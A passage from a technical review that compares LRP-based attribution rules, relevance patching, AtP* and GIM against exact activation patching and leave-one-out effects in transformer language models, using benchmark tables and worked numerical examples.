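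For a product of N factors, AttnLRP gives each factor 1/N of the relevance. With two factors, this is the half-rule, which AttnLRP applies to gates and to the products inside attention. One justification comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If all the factors are set to zero and restored one at a time in random order, the product stays at zero until the last factor returns. Each factor is equally likely to be last, so they get equal credit on average. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the split can depend on how the code groups the factors.

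For normalization, a tangent at the actual x would put almost everything in the leftover, which is the loss that Ali and colleagues found. Achtibat and colleagues therefore take the tangent at zero and discard the leftover. At x = 0 the normalization scale is √ε, so the tangent is x/√ε. Each output then depends on only one input, which gets the whole share, and the result is the same as the LN-rule. This derivation determines which input gets the share, but it does not show that a constant scale is a good approximation. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the tangent at zero has a slope of 1,000, whereas normalization multiplies a vector of unit variance by roughly 1.

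The rules in relevance patching are a mixture of the two approaches:

| Operation | Ali and colleagues | Achtibat and colleagues | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | constant scale | constant scale | constant scale |
| Attention weights | constant | softmax rule and half-rule | constant |
| Activation functions | ordinary gradient | identity rule | identity rule |
| Gated products | no special rule | half-rule | half-rule |

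### Automating the rules

A new architecture usually requires new LRP code. In late 2025, LXT supported Llama, Gemma, Qwen and a few other model families, with a separate modified copy of the model for each. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its rules for 47 operations covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in the computations of 15 architectures, including a speech recognition model.

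The main difficulty is that PyTorch stores only the values it needs for gradients. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so PyTorch does not keep a and b, but an LRP rule needs them to divide the relevance between the two terms. DynamicLRP postpones this step, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, and then divides the relevance. The detach trick avoids this problem because it multiplies by the activation only once, at the end.

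High coverage means that nearly every operation has a rule, but the rule may not be a good one. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the share between the two terms in proportion to their absolute sizes. In the first example of a linear layer, where the terms were 6 and −3, this would give shares of 2 and 1.

### Which rules give better explanations?

Because conservation permits several rules, researchers also test whether the shares pick out the right input tokens. Ali and colleagues replaced every token of a text with a placeholder, restored the tokens in order of their shares, largest first, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A larger area under the resulting curve means that the method ranked the important tokens higher. They tested the normalization rule and the attention rule separately:

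| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| LN-rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 |

The LN-rule accounts for most of the improvement. By itself it beat the attention rule on all nine datasets, which also included molecules and images. But in the patching test by Baroni and colleagues, removing the normalization scale from GPT-2 Small did not help. The two results are compatible because restoring a whole text token by token is a very different change from patching one residual vector, and because a ranking can be right even if the size of every share is wrong.

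Achtibat and colleagues used a related test for AttnLRP in 2024. They replaced tokens with a neutral baseline, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. For question answering, they checked how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer in the text. The table includes gradient-weighted attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers and was the strongest competing method on most of these tests.

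| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews (area) | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% | 60% |
| Rules of Ali and colleagues | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% | 91% |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% | 94% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% | 94% |

AttnLRP came first or tied for first on all four. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two sets of LRP rules on Mixtral to the model's additional nonlinear parts, which are gated MLP layers and a softmax that routes each token to some of several MLPs. The comparison cannot test the LN-rule, since both sets handle normalization in the same way. It also covers only input tokens, and Achtibat and colleagues did not compare any shares with the effects of patching internal activations.

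Arras and colleagues found a less consistent advantage for AttnLRP. They used more than 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". For each sentence where the model preferred the right verb form, they divided the difference between the singular and plural forms' logits among the tokens and checked whether the subject had one of the two largest shares.

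| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 8% | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 69% | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

Both sets of rules do far better than gradient times input, which does no better than chance on GPT-2 Small. AttnLRP does better on BERT and Llama, while holding attention weights constant works better on GPT-2. A third method, ALTI-Logit, did better still on GPT-2, with 87% for the small model and 89% for XL. It also holds the normalization scale and attention weights constant, but it gives each MLP layer's output a share without tracing that share further back. Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families. The test assumes that a model that chooses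 the right verb form does so because of the subject, which is plausible but not certain for every sentence.

These results support using constant scales and modified slopes to rank input tokens, but they do not settle how to treat attention weights. Arras and colleagues suggested that the same rules might also outperform gradients at the task Kramár and colleagues studied with attribution patching.

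## Does relevance patching match activation patching better than plain gradients?

In the experiments that introduced relevance patching (RelP), its estimates correlated better with exact patching effects than those from plain gradients (attribution patching) in 23 of 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where attribution patching is weakest. But those comparisons come from a single task, and estimates can correlate well with the exact effects while still getting their size wrong. RelP's advantage is less consistent in tests of circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a task.

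### From shares to patching effects

LRP gives an activation a the share a · ρ. The propagation coefficient ρ is the gradient that backpropagation returns once the LRP rules are in place. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep this coefficient but multiply it by the patch difference:

attribution patching: δ · ∇f(a)

relevance patching: δ · ρ

The rest of the procedure is the same as in attribution patching, and it also takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Conservation fixes the sum of the shares a · ρ, but it doesn't fix the effect of replacing a with a value from another prompt. Only a comparison with exact patches can show whether ρ predicts that effect.

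Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list holding attention weights constant as one of their rules, but they did not use it in any of their experiments. For GPT-2 and Pythia, their only changes were to hold the normalization scale constant and apply the identity rule to the activation functions. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated MLP layers, they added the half-rule. In all eight models, the backward pass through the attention layers used the ordinary gradient.

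### Indirect object identification in eight models

The test used 100 pairs of IOI prompts built from three sentence templates. The prompts in each pair differed only in having the subject and indirect object swapped. The metric was the logit of the original prompt's answer minus that of the patch prompt's answer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, then computed the Pearson correlation between each set of estimates and the exact effects. A correlation of 1 means that the estimates, plotted against the exact effects, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

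| Patched activation | Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Qwen2-7B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Plain gradient | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Residual stream | RelP | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.549 | 0.769 |
| Attention outputs | Plain gradient | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.395 | 0.942 |
| Attention outputs | RelP | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.569 | 0.956 |
| MLP outputs | Plain gradient | 0.195 | 0.006 | 0.471 | 0.910 |
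| MLP outputs | RelP | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.622 | 0.952 |

Relevance patching raised the correlation with activation patching, averaged over all eight models, from 0.48 to 0.93 for MLP outputs, from 0.61 to 0.84 for the residual stream and from 0.82 to 0.91 for attention outputs. Nanda had found the gradient estimates for MLP0 in GPT-2 Small unreliable, but in the plots for that model, the relevance patching estimates for MLP0 look much like the exact effects.

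RelP did worse than plain gradients only on the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where it scored 0.962 and plain gradients scored 0.979, which left little room for improvement. In most of the other models, RelP improved the attention-output score by only a few hundredths, and most of the rise in the average comes from GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B.

RelP's weak results on Qwen2-7B are a more serious problem. Its correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 mean that a straight line through the estimates accounts for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the exact effects. That is not much better than the R² of 0.27 that Syed and colleagues found for plain gradients in their docstring model. RelP's rules can't be the whole explanation, because the same rules gave correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 in Qwen2-0.5B. Size may be the cause, but Qwen2-7B is by far the largest of the eight models, so there is no similar-sized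 model to compare it with.

### Which rule does the work?

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues always applied the rules together, so their results don't show how much each one contributes. For GPT-2 and Pythia, however, they used only the constant scale and the identity rule, so neither the half-rule nor any change to attention is necessary for a large improvement in those models.

Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalization from GPT-2 Small and found no improvement in the residual stream estimates. They concluded that the attention softmax and the MLP layers must limit the accuracy. But RelP reached a correlation of 0.968 on the residual stream of the original GPT-2 Small with the ordinary softmax gradient, so the softmax is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a high correlation. RelP's identity rule in the MLP layers may account for most of the improvement. Or freezing the layer normalization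 scale may help in the original model even though removing layer normalization did not, since removal also changed the rest of the network. The RelP experiment also measured accuracy by correlation, while the removal experiment added up absolute errors. Running RelP with one rule at a time would help to separate these explanations.

Kramár and colleagues analysed what freezing the scale should do, although they did not test it on a language model. As in their analysis of the ordinary gradient, the original residual vector has length 1, and the new one has a part p along it and a part q at right angles. The error of the frozen estimate for the normalized vector is then

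|√(p² + q²) − 1|,

which is just the difference in length between the two vectors. If the angle between them is more than 60 degrees, freezing always gives a smaller error than the ordinary gradient, except in unusual cases where p is greater than 1. If the new vector is close to the old one, freezing often makes the error larger.

Kramár and colleagues therefore expect freezing to help with patches to the residual stream but generally not with patches to single heads or neurons. The RelP results fit the first prediction, since the residual stream estimates improved in every model. They provide less evidence about the second, because the test covered the outputs of attention and MLP layers rather than single neurons and always used the identity rule as well.

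### What a correlation leaves out

The Pearson correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were three times the true effect, or if every estimate were off by the same amount. This is harmless for choosing which components to examine first, but a correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean that a component with an estimated effect of 0.5 has a true effect close to 0.5.

A few large effects or estimates can also determine the correlation. Suppose one component has an effect of 10 and 99 others have effects of around 0.1, some positive and some negative. A method that estimates the large effect correctly but assigns the others random values of about 0.1 gets a correlation of about 0.99. If a method instead estimates the 99 small effects perfectly but gives the last component an estimate of 10 when its effect is zero, the correlation is only about 0.1. A score as low as the 0.006 for MLP outputs in GPT-2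 Large could therefore come from one badly estimated layer, and correcting that layer's estimates could account for much of the rise to 0.956.

A rank correlation such as Spearman's compares only the order of the effects, so it is less sensitive to a few extreme values than Pearson's. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives both measures for plain attribution patching in two models that control robots. The Pearson correlation with activation patching was 0.946 and the Spearman correlation 0.972 for GR00T N1.7, compared with 0.089 and 0.097 for π0.5. When one kind of perturbation was excluded, the Spearman correlation for π0.5 rose to 0.251, while the Pearson correlation barely changed, to 0.097. Even the higher value was not statistically significant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give only Pearson correlations, so it is unclear how well RelP orders the many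 components with smaller effects.

### Subject-verb agreement

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested whether RelP finds the right components. They compared it with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. They used 10 points, so integrated gradients needed 10 backward passes, while RelP needed one.

The task was for Pythia-70M to choose the verb form that matches the subject in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct an activation from a few active features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 300 examples to choose features and tested the resulting circuits on 100 others. They left the first third of each circuit out of the test because early layers mainly process particular words, which may differ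 between the two sets.

To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured how much of the behaviour survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the metric, and "nothing" means every component has its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's score. They also removed the circuit from the model, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is complete.

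RelP and integrated gradients gave circuits of similar faithfulness. RelP did somewhat better when the circuits consisted of neurons, or when they left out the error terms for what the autoencoders fail to reproduce in the attention and MLP layers. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The test supports RelP as a substitute for integrated gradients that needs less compute, but it checks only which components rank highest, and only in a very small model.

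Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, ran a similar test on the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. Their version does hold the attention weights constant. On four kinds of agreement sentences, RelP found better circuits than integrated gradients with 10 steps in almost every setting. Its circuits of about 200 MLP neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP had only a slight advantage for autoencoder features of MLP outputs and none for features of the residual stream. It also did better when the attribution scores measured each activation from zero instead of comparing it with a second prompt, which matters for ordinary text that has no matching second prompt.

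### AtP\*: saturated attention and cancelling effects

RelP changes the gradient at normalization and in the MLP layers. AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved version of attribution patching, doesn't change the gradient in either place but corrects two other problems.

The first correction handles saturated attention by recomputing the attention weights exactly for patched queries and keys. Doing this for all of them takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

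The second correction, GradDrop, is for effects that nearly cancel. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which requires one backward pass per layer, and combines the results:

GradDrop score = (1/(L − 1)) Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|

where L is the number of layers and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose that a component in a 24-layer model has a direct effect of +5 and an indirect effect of −4 through a single later layer, but the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −5. The ordinary estimate is 0, although the true effect is 1. Blocking the later layer gives 5, and blocking any other layer still gives 0, so the score is 5/23, or 0.22. This is still far from the true size, but the component no longer drops to the bottom of the ranking.

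Kramár and colleagues judged the methods by how many forward passes it takes to find and check the components with the largest effects. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching did better than the gradient-free alternatives they tried. The attention correction accounted for most of the further improvement in finding queries and keys. GradDrop recovered some neurons that plain gradients had missed, but its benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They recommend the full method for a single prompt pair. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for attention components, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

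They also propose a check for components that the ranking missed. It patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and uses the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any single one, at a chosen confidence level.

These results concern ranks, so they don't show how close the estimates are to the exact effects. They also come from patching corrupted values into the clean run. On IOI, AtP\* did noticeably worse when patching clean values into the corrupted run, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this.

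### GIM: estimating several changes at once

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), from Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, is closer to RelP. In the backward pass, GIM freezes the normalization scale, flattens the attention weights before computing the softmax gradient, and halves the gradient at products, both inside attention and at MLP gates. But it leaves the gradient of the activation function unchanged.

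The change to the softmax addresses a form of self-repair. If an attention head attends to two positions that hold the same information, reducing one attention score moves weight to the other position, and the output barely changes. The gradient with respect to the score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ are the attention weights and gₖ is the gradient of the output z with respect to each weight. When the positions with large weights have equal g, their terms vanish.

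If three positions have attention weights 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and values 1, 1 and 0, the output is 0.99. Removing the first position lowers it only to 0.98, but removing the first two lowers it to 0. The gradient for the first score is 0.495 · 0.01, or about 0.005. GIM divides the scores by a temperature of 2 before taking the softmax, which changes the weights to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The same formula then gives 0.031, about six times as much.

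GIM is therefore meant to estimate a different quantity from the one ordinary activation patching measures. If a researcher patches one component and the attention weights compensate, that compensation is part of the exact effect. GIM is meant to estimate what would happen if all the interacting scores changed together. Edin and colleagues say that the right choice depends on the causal question. They also say that their assumption that every patch affects all the interacting scores may fail for some inputs and models.

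They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which ranks the edges of a model by their estimated importance and builds circuits of increasing size from the top of the list. Everything outside the circuit receives activations from another prompt. MIB measures faithfulness at each size and summarizes it in two ways, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes:

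- CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and the measure favours components that help the model give the right answer.
- CMD is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, and the measure favours circuits that behave like the full model.

The table gives CPR for GIM and three other ways of scoring edges. The average covers 11 combinations of model and task. Exact patching has no average because it required too much compute for most of them.

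| How edges are scored | Average | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact patch of each edge | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

GIM did better than exact patching in both Qwen columns. An estimate of a single patch cannot be more accurate than the patch itself, so a high CPR doesn't show that a method matches activation patching. The benchmark replaces many edges at once, and patching them one at a time can understate the importance of edges that compensate for each other. Scores above 1 also mean that a circuit's output favors the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, which happens when the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer. On CMD, GIM was only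 about as good as integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, which their CMD scores don't measure because the edges were ranked by absolute value.

Unlike the RelP experiments, theirs tested each change separately, though for input tokens rather than patches. They removed the highest-ranked tokens step by step and measured the average drop in the model's output, where a larger drop means a better ranking. The table shows the results for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.

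| Version | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Without the frozen scale | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Without halving at products | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Freezing the scale and halving the gradient at products matter far more here than the softmax change. This is consistent with RelP's good results with an ordinary softmax gradient. For Qwen-2.5 3B, however, freezing the scale did not improve the token ranking on any of the six datasets by this measure. On most of them, it did improve results on the companion measure, which removes the lowest-ranked tokens first.

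### Relevance patching in circuit tests

Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on MIB, using Llama 3.1 8B and CMD. They call it the best-performing method on the benchmark, but their own figures show little difference from plain gradients:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
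| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP did better than plain gradients on the difficult science questions but worse on the easy ones and on multiple choice. The RelP row also shows the best of several variants. Plain gradients were so close to perfect on IOI and arithmetic that the benchmark had little room to show an improvement. A method can evidently find a good circuit of heads and MLP layers without estimating every effect well.

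Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared RelP with integrated gradients on six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers on the same example had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36. For each task, Li and Subramani built a circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. Of the components in either method's circuit for a task, 23% were in both, or 16% when the components were single neurons. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56% by the same measure.

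Two rankings this different can't both be close to the exact one. If two sets of estimates each had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the exact effects, their correlation with each other would be at least 0.80. The Spearman figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because it gives the many components with negligible effects as much weight as the important ones. But the circuits also differ, and they contain only high-ranked components. Li and Subramani did not compare the scores with exact patches of single components, so their results don't show which method is closer.

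Other work uses RelP to choose or connect neurons. *ADAG* (2026), a system that writes descriptions of attribution graphs, uses it to select neurons and a similar calculation to weight the edges between them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses it to look for neurons involved in subject-verb agreement. The paper multiplies ρ by each neuron's activation instead of by a patch difference, checks against integrated gradients, and treats high-scoring neurons as candidates that may have a causal effect.

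## When do the relevance rules give the wrong size of effect?

The rules behind relevance patching divide up a score the model has already produced, which amounts to comparing the model's activations with zero. A patch instead compares them with activations from another prompt. The rules are exact if a patch sets everything they act on to zero. For other patches, they can be wrong by a large factor, even where the plain gradient is right.

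### Comparison with zero

In a linear network without biases, the choice of comparison makes no difference. If z = 3x₁ − x₂, the coefficient of x₁ is 3 whether x₁ drops to zero or changes to its value on another prompt. For a nonlinear function g, the exact coefficient depends on both ends of the patch. For a change from z to z′, it is

(g(z′) − g(z)) / (z′ − z),

the slope of the straight line between the two points on the curve. The gradient is the limit of this slope as z′ approaches z. The identity rule uses g(z)/z, which is the slope for z′ = 0 as long as g(0) = 0. Li and Subramani state the rule only for functions that meet this condition, as GELU and SiLU do.

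Arora and colleagues derive the half-rule from a similar comparison. Once the identity rule has turned the activation function into a constant factor, both factors of a gated layer are linear in the layer's input, so doubling the input quadruples the output. By Euler's theorem, gradient times input is twice the output. Halving the gradient makes them equal, which restores conservation, or "completeness" as they call it. The LN-rule also satisfies completeness, since a vector of zeros is still zero after normalization.

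If a′ is the activation after the patch, the relevance patching estimate has two parts:

δ · ρ = a′ · ρ − a · ρ

For a single activation function or product, a · ρ is exactly the old output, so all of the error comes from a′ · ρ, which approximates the new output using a coefficient computed from the old values. A gradient, by contrast, is accurate for very small changes because, as Arras and colleagues put it, it explains the derivative of the score rather than the score itself.

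### The identity rule on single neurons

The table applies the identity rule to the earlier GELU patches. These numbers and those for the half-rule below are calculated from the formulas, not measured in an experiment.

| Change in the neuron's input | Exact change | Plain gradient | Identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 | −0.84 |
| 0 to 1 | +0.84 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 to −3 | −1.96 | −5.43 | −4.89 |
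| −3 to 2 | +1.96 | −0.06 | +0.007 |

The rule is exact for the first patch because that patch ends at zero, but it does not help with saturation. At −3, the line from the origin to the curve is as flat as the curve, so the rule predicts almost no effect when the patch switches the neuron on. SiLU's tail is less flat, so the rule predicts +0.24 for the same patch, an eighth of the true change.

When the patch switches the neuron off, the estimate is still two and a half times the true effect. The rule correctly subtracts the old output of 1.95, but it estimates the new output as 0.98 · (−3) = −2.93, when the actual value is about zero.

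The error remains for small patches too. At z = 1, the identity rule's coefficient is 0.84 and the slope of GELU is 1.08, so the rule underestimates the effect of a tiny change by 22%. In the dip of the GELU curve, the rule can also give the wrong sign. When z goes from −1 to −3, the output rises by 0.15, while the gradient estimate is +0.17 and the identity rule's estimate is −0.32.

### The half-rule on products

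For a product that starts with a = 2 and b = 3, the half-rule gives these estimates:

| Patch | Exact change | Plain gradient | Half-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors to zero | −6 | −12 | −6 |
| Only a to zero | −6 | −6 | −3 |
| Only a doubled | +6 | +6 | +3 |
| Both factors doubled | +18 | +12 | +6 |
| a to 3, b to 2 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

The second row shows that the half-rule can give the wrong size even when the comparison is with zero. The rule is exact if both factors go to zero together, but if only one does, it gives half the true change, because it assigns the other half of the credit to the factor that stayed the same.

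Edin and colleagues justify halving with an example in which both factors depend on one input. If X = 3, Q = 4X and K = 5X, the product QK is 180. Setting X to zero therefore lowers the product by 180. The gradient predicts a drop of 360, and halving that gives the correct answer. But if X falls by only a tenth, to 2.7, the product falls by 34.2, while the gradient predicts 36 and the half-rule 18. If X doubles, the product rises by 540, while the gradient predicts 360 and the half-rule 180. In this example, the half-rule is more accurate than the gradient only if the patch moves X more than halfway to zero or past it.

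The errors also compound. When a small change passes through three gated layers in sequence, its estimated effect on the output is an eighth of the true effect, while the estimate for a change that bypasses those layers through the residual stream isn't reduced.

In a SwiGLU neuron, whether the two rules help depends on the direction of the patch. In the earlier example, the gate's input rose from −3 to 2 and the other factor from 1 to 3, which changed the hidden value by +5.43. The rules together predict −0.02, so the estimate still misses the neuron's effect. For the reverse patch, the exact change is −5.43. The rules predict −8.4, which is too large in magnitude but much closer than the gradient's prediction of −19.9.

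### Using the other prompt as the reference

DeepLIFT, an older method introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), avoids the fixed comparison with zero by comparing each activation with its value on a reference input. For functions of one input, its Rescale rule uses the change in output divided by the change in input. If the input barely changes, the rule uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), LRP passes back the output value, while DeepLIFT passes back the output's difference from the baseline.

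With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule for GELU is the identity rule. With the other prompt as the reference, its coefficient for the patch from −3 to 2 is 1.96/5 = 0.39, which gives the exact change. A product has a similar solution. Averaging each factor over the two prompts gives

½(b + b′) · Δa + ½(a + a′) · Δb = a′b′ − ab,

which is exact for every row of the half-rule table. Attribution patching already runs both prompts, so these values are available.

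Patching one component rarely moves a later neuron all the way to its value on the other prompt. Suppose a GELU neuron's input is 2 on one prompt and −3 on the other, but patching a single head only lowers it from 2 to 1.5. The output falls by 0.55. The average slope between the two prompts' inputs, 0.39, predicts a fall of 0.20, while the identity rule predicts 0.49 and the plain gradient predicts 0.54. The best coefficient depends on which component is patched, so a single backward pass can't provide it for all of them.

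### Why are the correlations still high?

Despite these errors, relevance patching had a correlation above 0.9 with exact patching in 16 of the 24 comparisons by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues. Several reasons could explain this, and some have better evidence than others.

One possible explanation is that the patches hardly change the length of the residual vector, which would make the frozen scale nearly right. The two prompts in each pair differ only in which name appears where, and swapping the entries of a vector is a simple model of such a patch. In the earlier example, the model normalized (3, 4) and passed it to a gated neuron with an output of 11.4. Replacing (3, 4) with (4, 3) keeps the length at 5 and raises the output by 0.35. The three relevance rules together predict +0.48, and the plain gradient predicts +2.48. For the reverse swap, both predictions have the wrong sign, but the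 rules' +0.49 is again closer than the gradient's +1.75. The better residual stream estimates fit this explanation, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not report how much the lengths changed.

The rules may also rescale all components by a similar factor, which would not change a Pearson correlation. The half-rule does this to small patches that pass through one gate, but components differ in how many gates lie on their paths, so the factor should differ too. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gates, yet their correlations are among the highest. A common factor could at most keep an error from lowering the correlation. It could not explain why relevance patching correlates *better* than the plain gradient.

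Zhang and colleagues found that in plain-gradient estimates of patching effects, the errors of many components on a single prompt have the same sign. They did not test relevance patching. A correlation between the estimated and exact effects ignores any constant offset that results. To detect a shared factor or offset, one could fit a straight line to the exact effects as a function of the estimates and report its slope and intercept alongside the correlation.

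Rezaei Jafari and colleagues favour a third explanation, that gradients in deep networks are noisy and LRP's rules reduce the noise. However, they did not measure noise, and the identity rule does not look like a noise filter. It changes a GELU neuron's coefficient predictably, lowering it if the neuron's input is positive and raising it if the input is negative, by at most 0.24 in either case. These changes could still matter when they add up over the 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small.

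Comparisons with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points, give some indirect support to the idea of a steadier gradient. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used eight points in Pythia-1B, and 44 of the top 50 neurons for subject-verb agreement were the same under both methods. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. This overlap is evidence about the neurons' ranking, not the size of their effects. Li and Subramani found much less agreement between the methods, but every model they tested has gated MLP layers, which Pythia lacks. The half-rule may contribute to the difference, although the tasks and the ways of choosing components also differed.

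### Relevance and leave-one-out effects

You et al. compared LRP with exact effects more directly, for input tokens. An input's leave-one-out score is the change in the model's output when only that input is removed. In a linear network without biases, the LRP shares equal these scores.

They first show that this fails for a product of three numbers. Let y = x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4, so y = 24. AttnLRP splits each product equally, so the result depends on the order of multiplication:

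| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, computing (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, computing x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same gradients and leave-one-out scores, and any patch would have the same effect in both. Yet AttnLRP gives x₁ twice the share in one network that it gets in the other. Gradient times input matches leave-one-out here, with 24 for each input, because y is linear in each factor separately. Conservation requires the shares to add up to 24, so it rules out correct single-input effects when the inputs multiply one another.

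To test the same weakness in a trained network, You and colleagues used attention without a softmax. The output is then a product of three matrices, QKᵀV, and computing it as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) gives the same result. They built a version of the network for each order, with the same weights in both, and after training it recognized handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The AttnLRP scores of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79. Both sets of scores were essentially unrelated to the exact effects of setting single pixels to zero, with correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave both versions identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the exact effects, so a method can give equivalent networks the same scores and still be wrong.

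DeepLIFT has the same weakness as AttnLRP, according to *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), because it also depends on a network's internal structure. An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two matrix products, so this particular regrouping is impossible.

The next experiment used BERT-base, a 12-layer model, on two sets of film reviews. You et al. masked one token at a time and compared the effects with the scores from AttnLRP and from the variant by Ali et al. that holds attention weights constant. The table also gives the results of a deletion test like that of Achtibat et al. In this test, a larger gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant tokens first means a better ranking.

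| Scores | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Deletion gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Holding the weights constant more than doubles the correlation on SST but makes almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that words in the longer IMDB reviews carry overlapping information. On SST, the gain came from the later layers. Holding the weights constant only in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only layers 1 to 6.

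There are two proposed reasons why AttnLRP's softmax rule might do harm. When its scores carry no information, a softmax still spreads attention evenly, so some of the relevance reflects this default. And when the scores are large but similar, the local slope is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a token.

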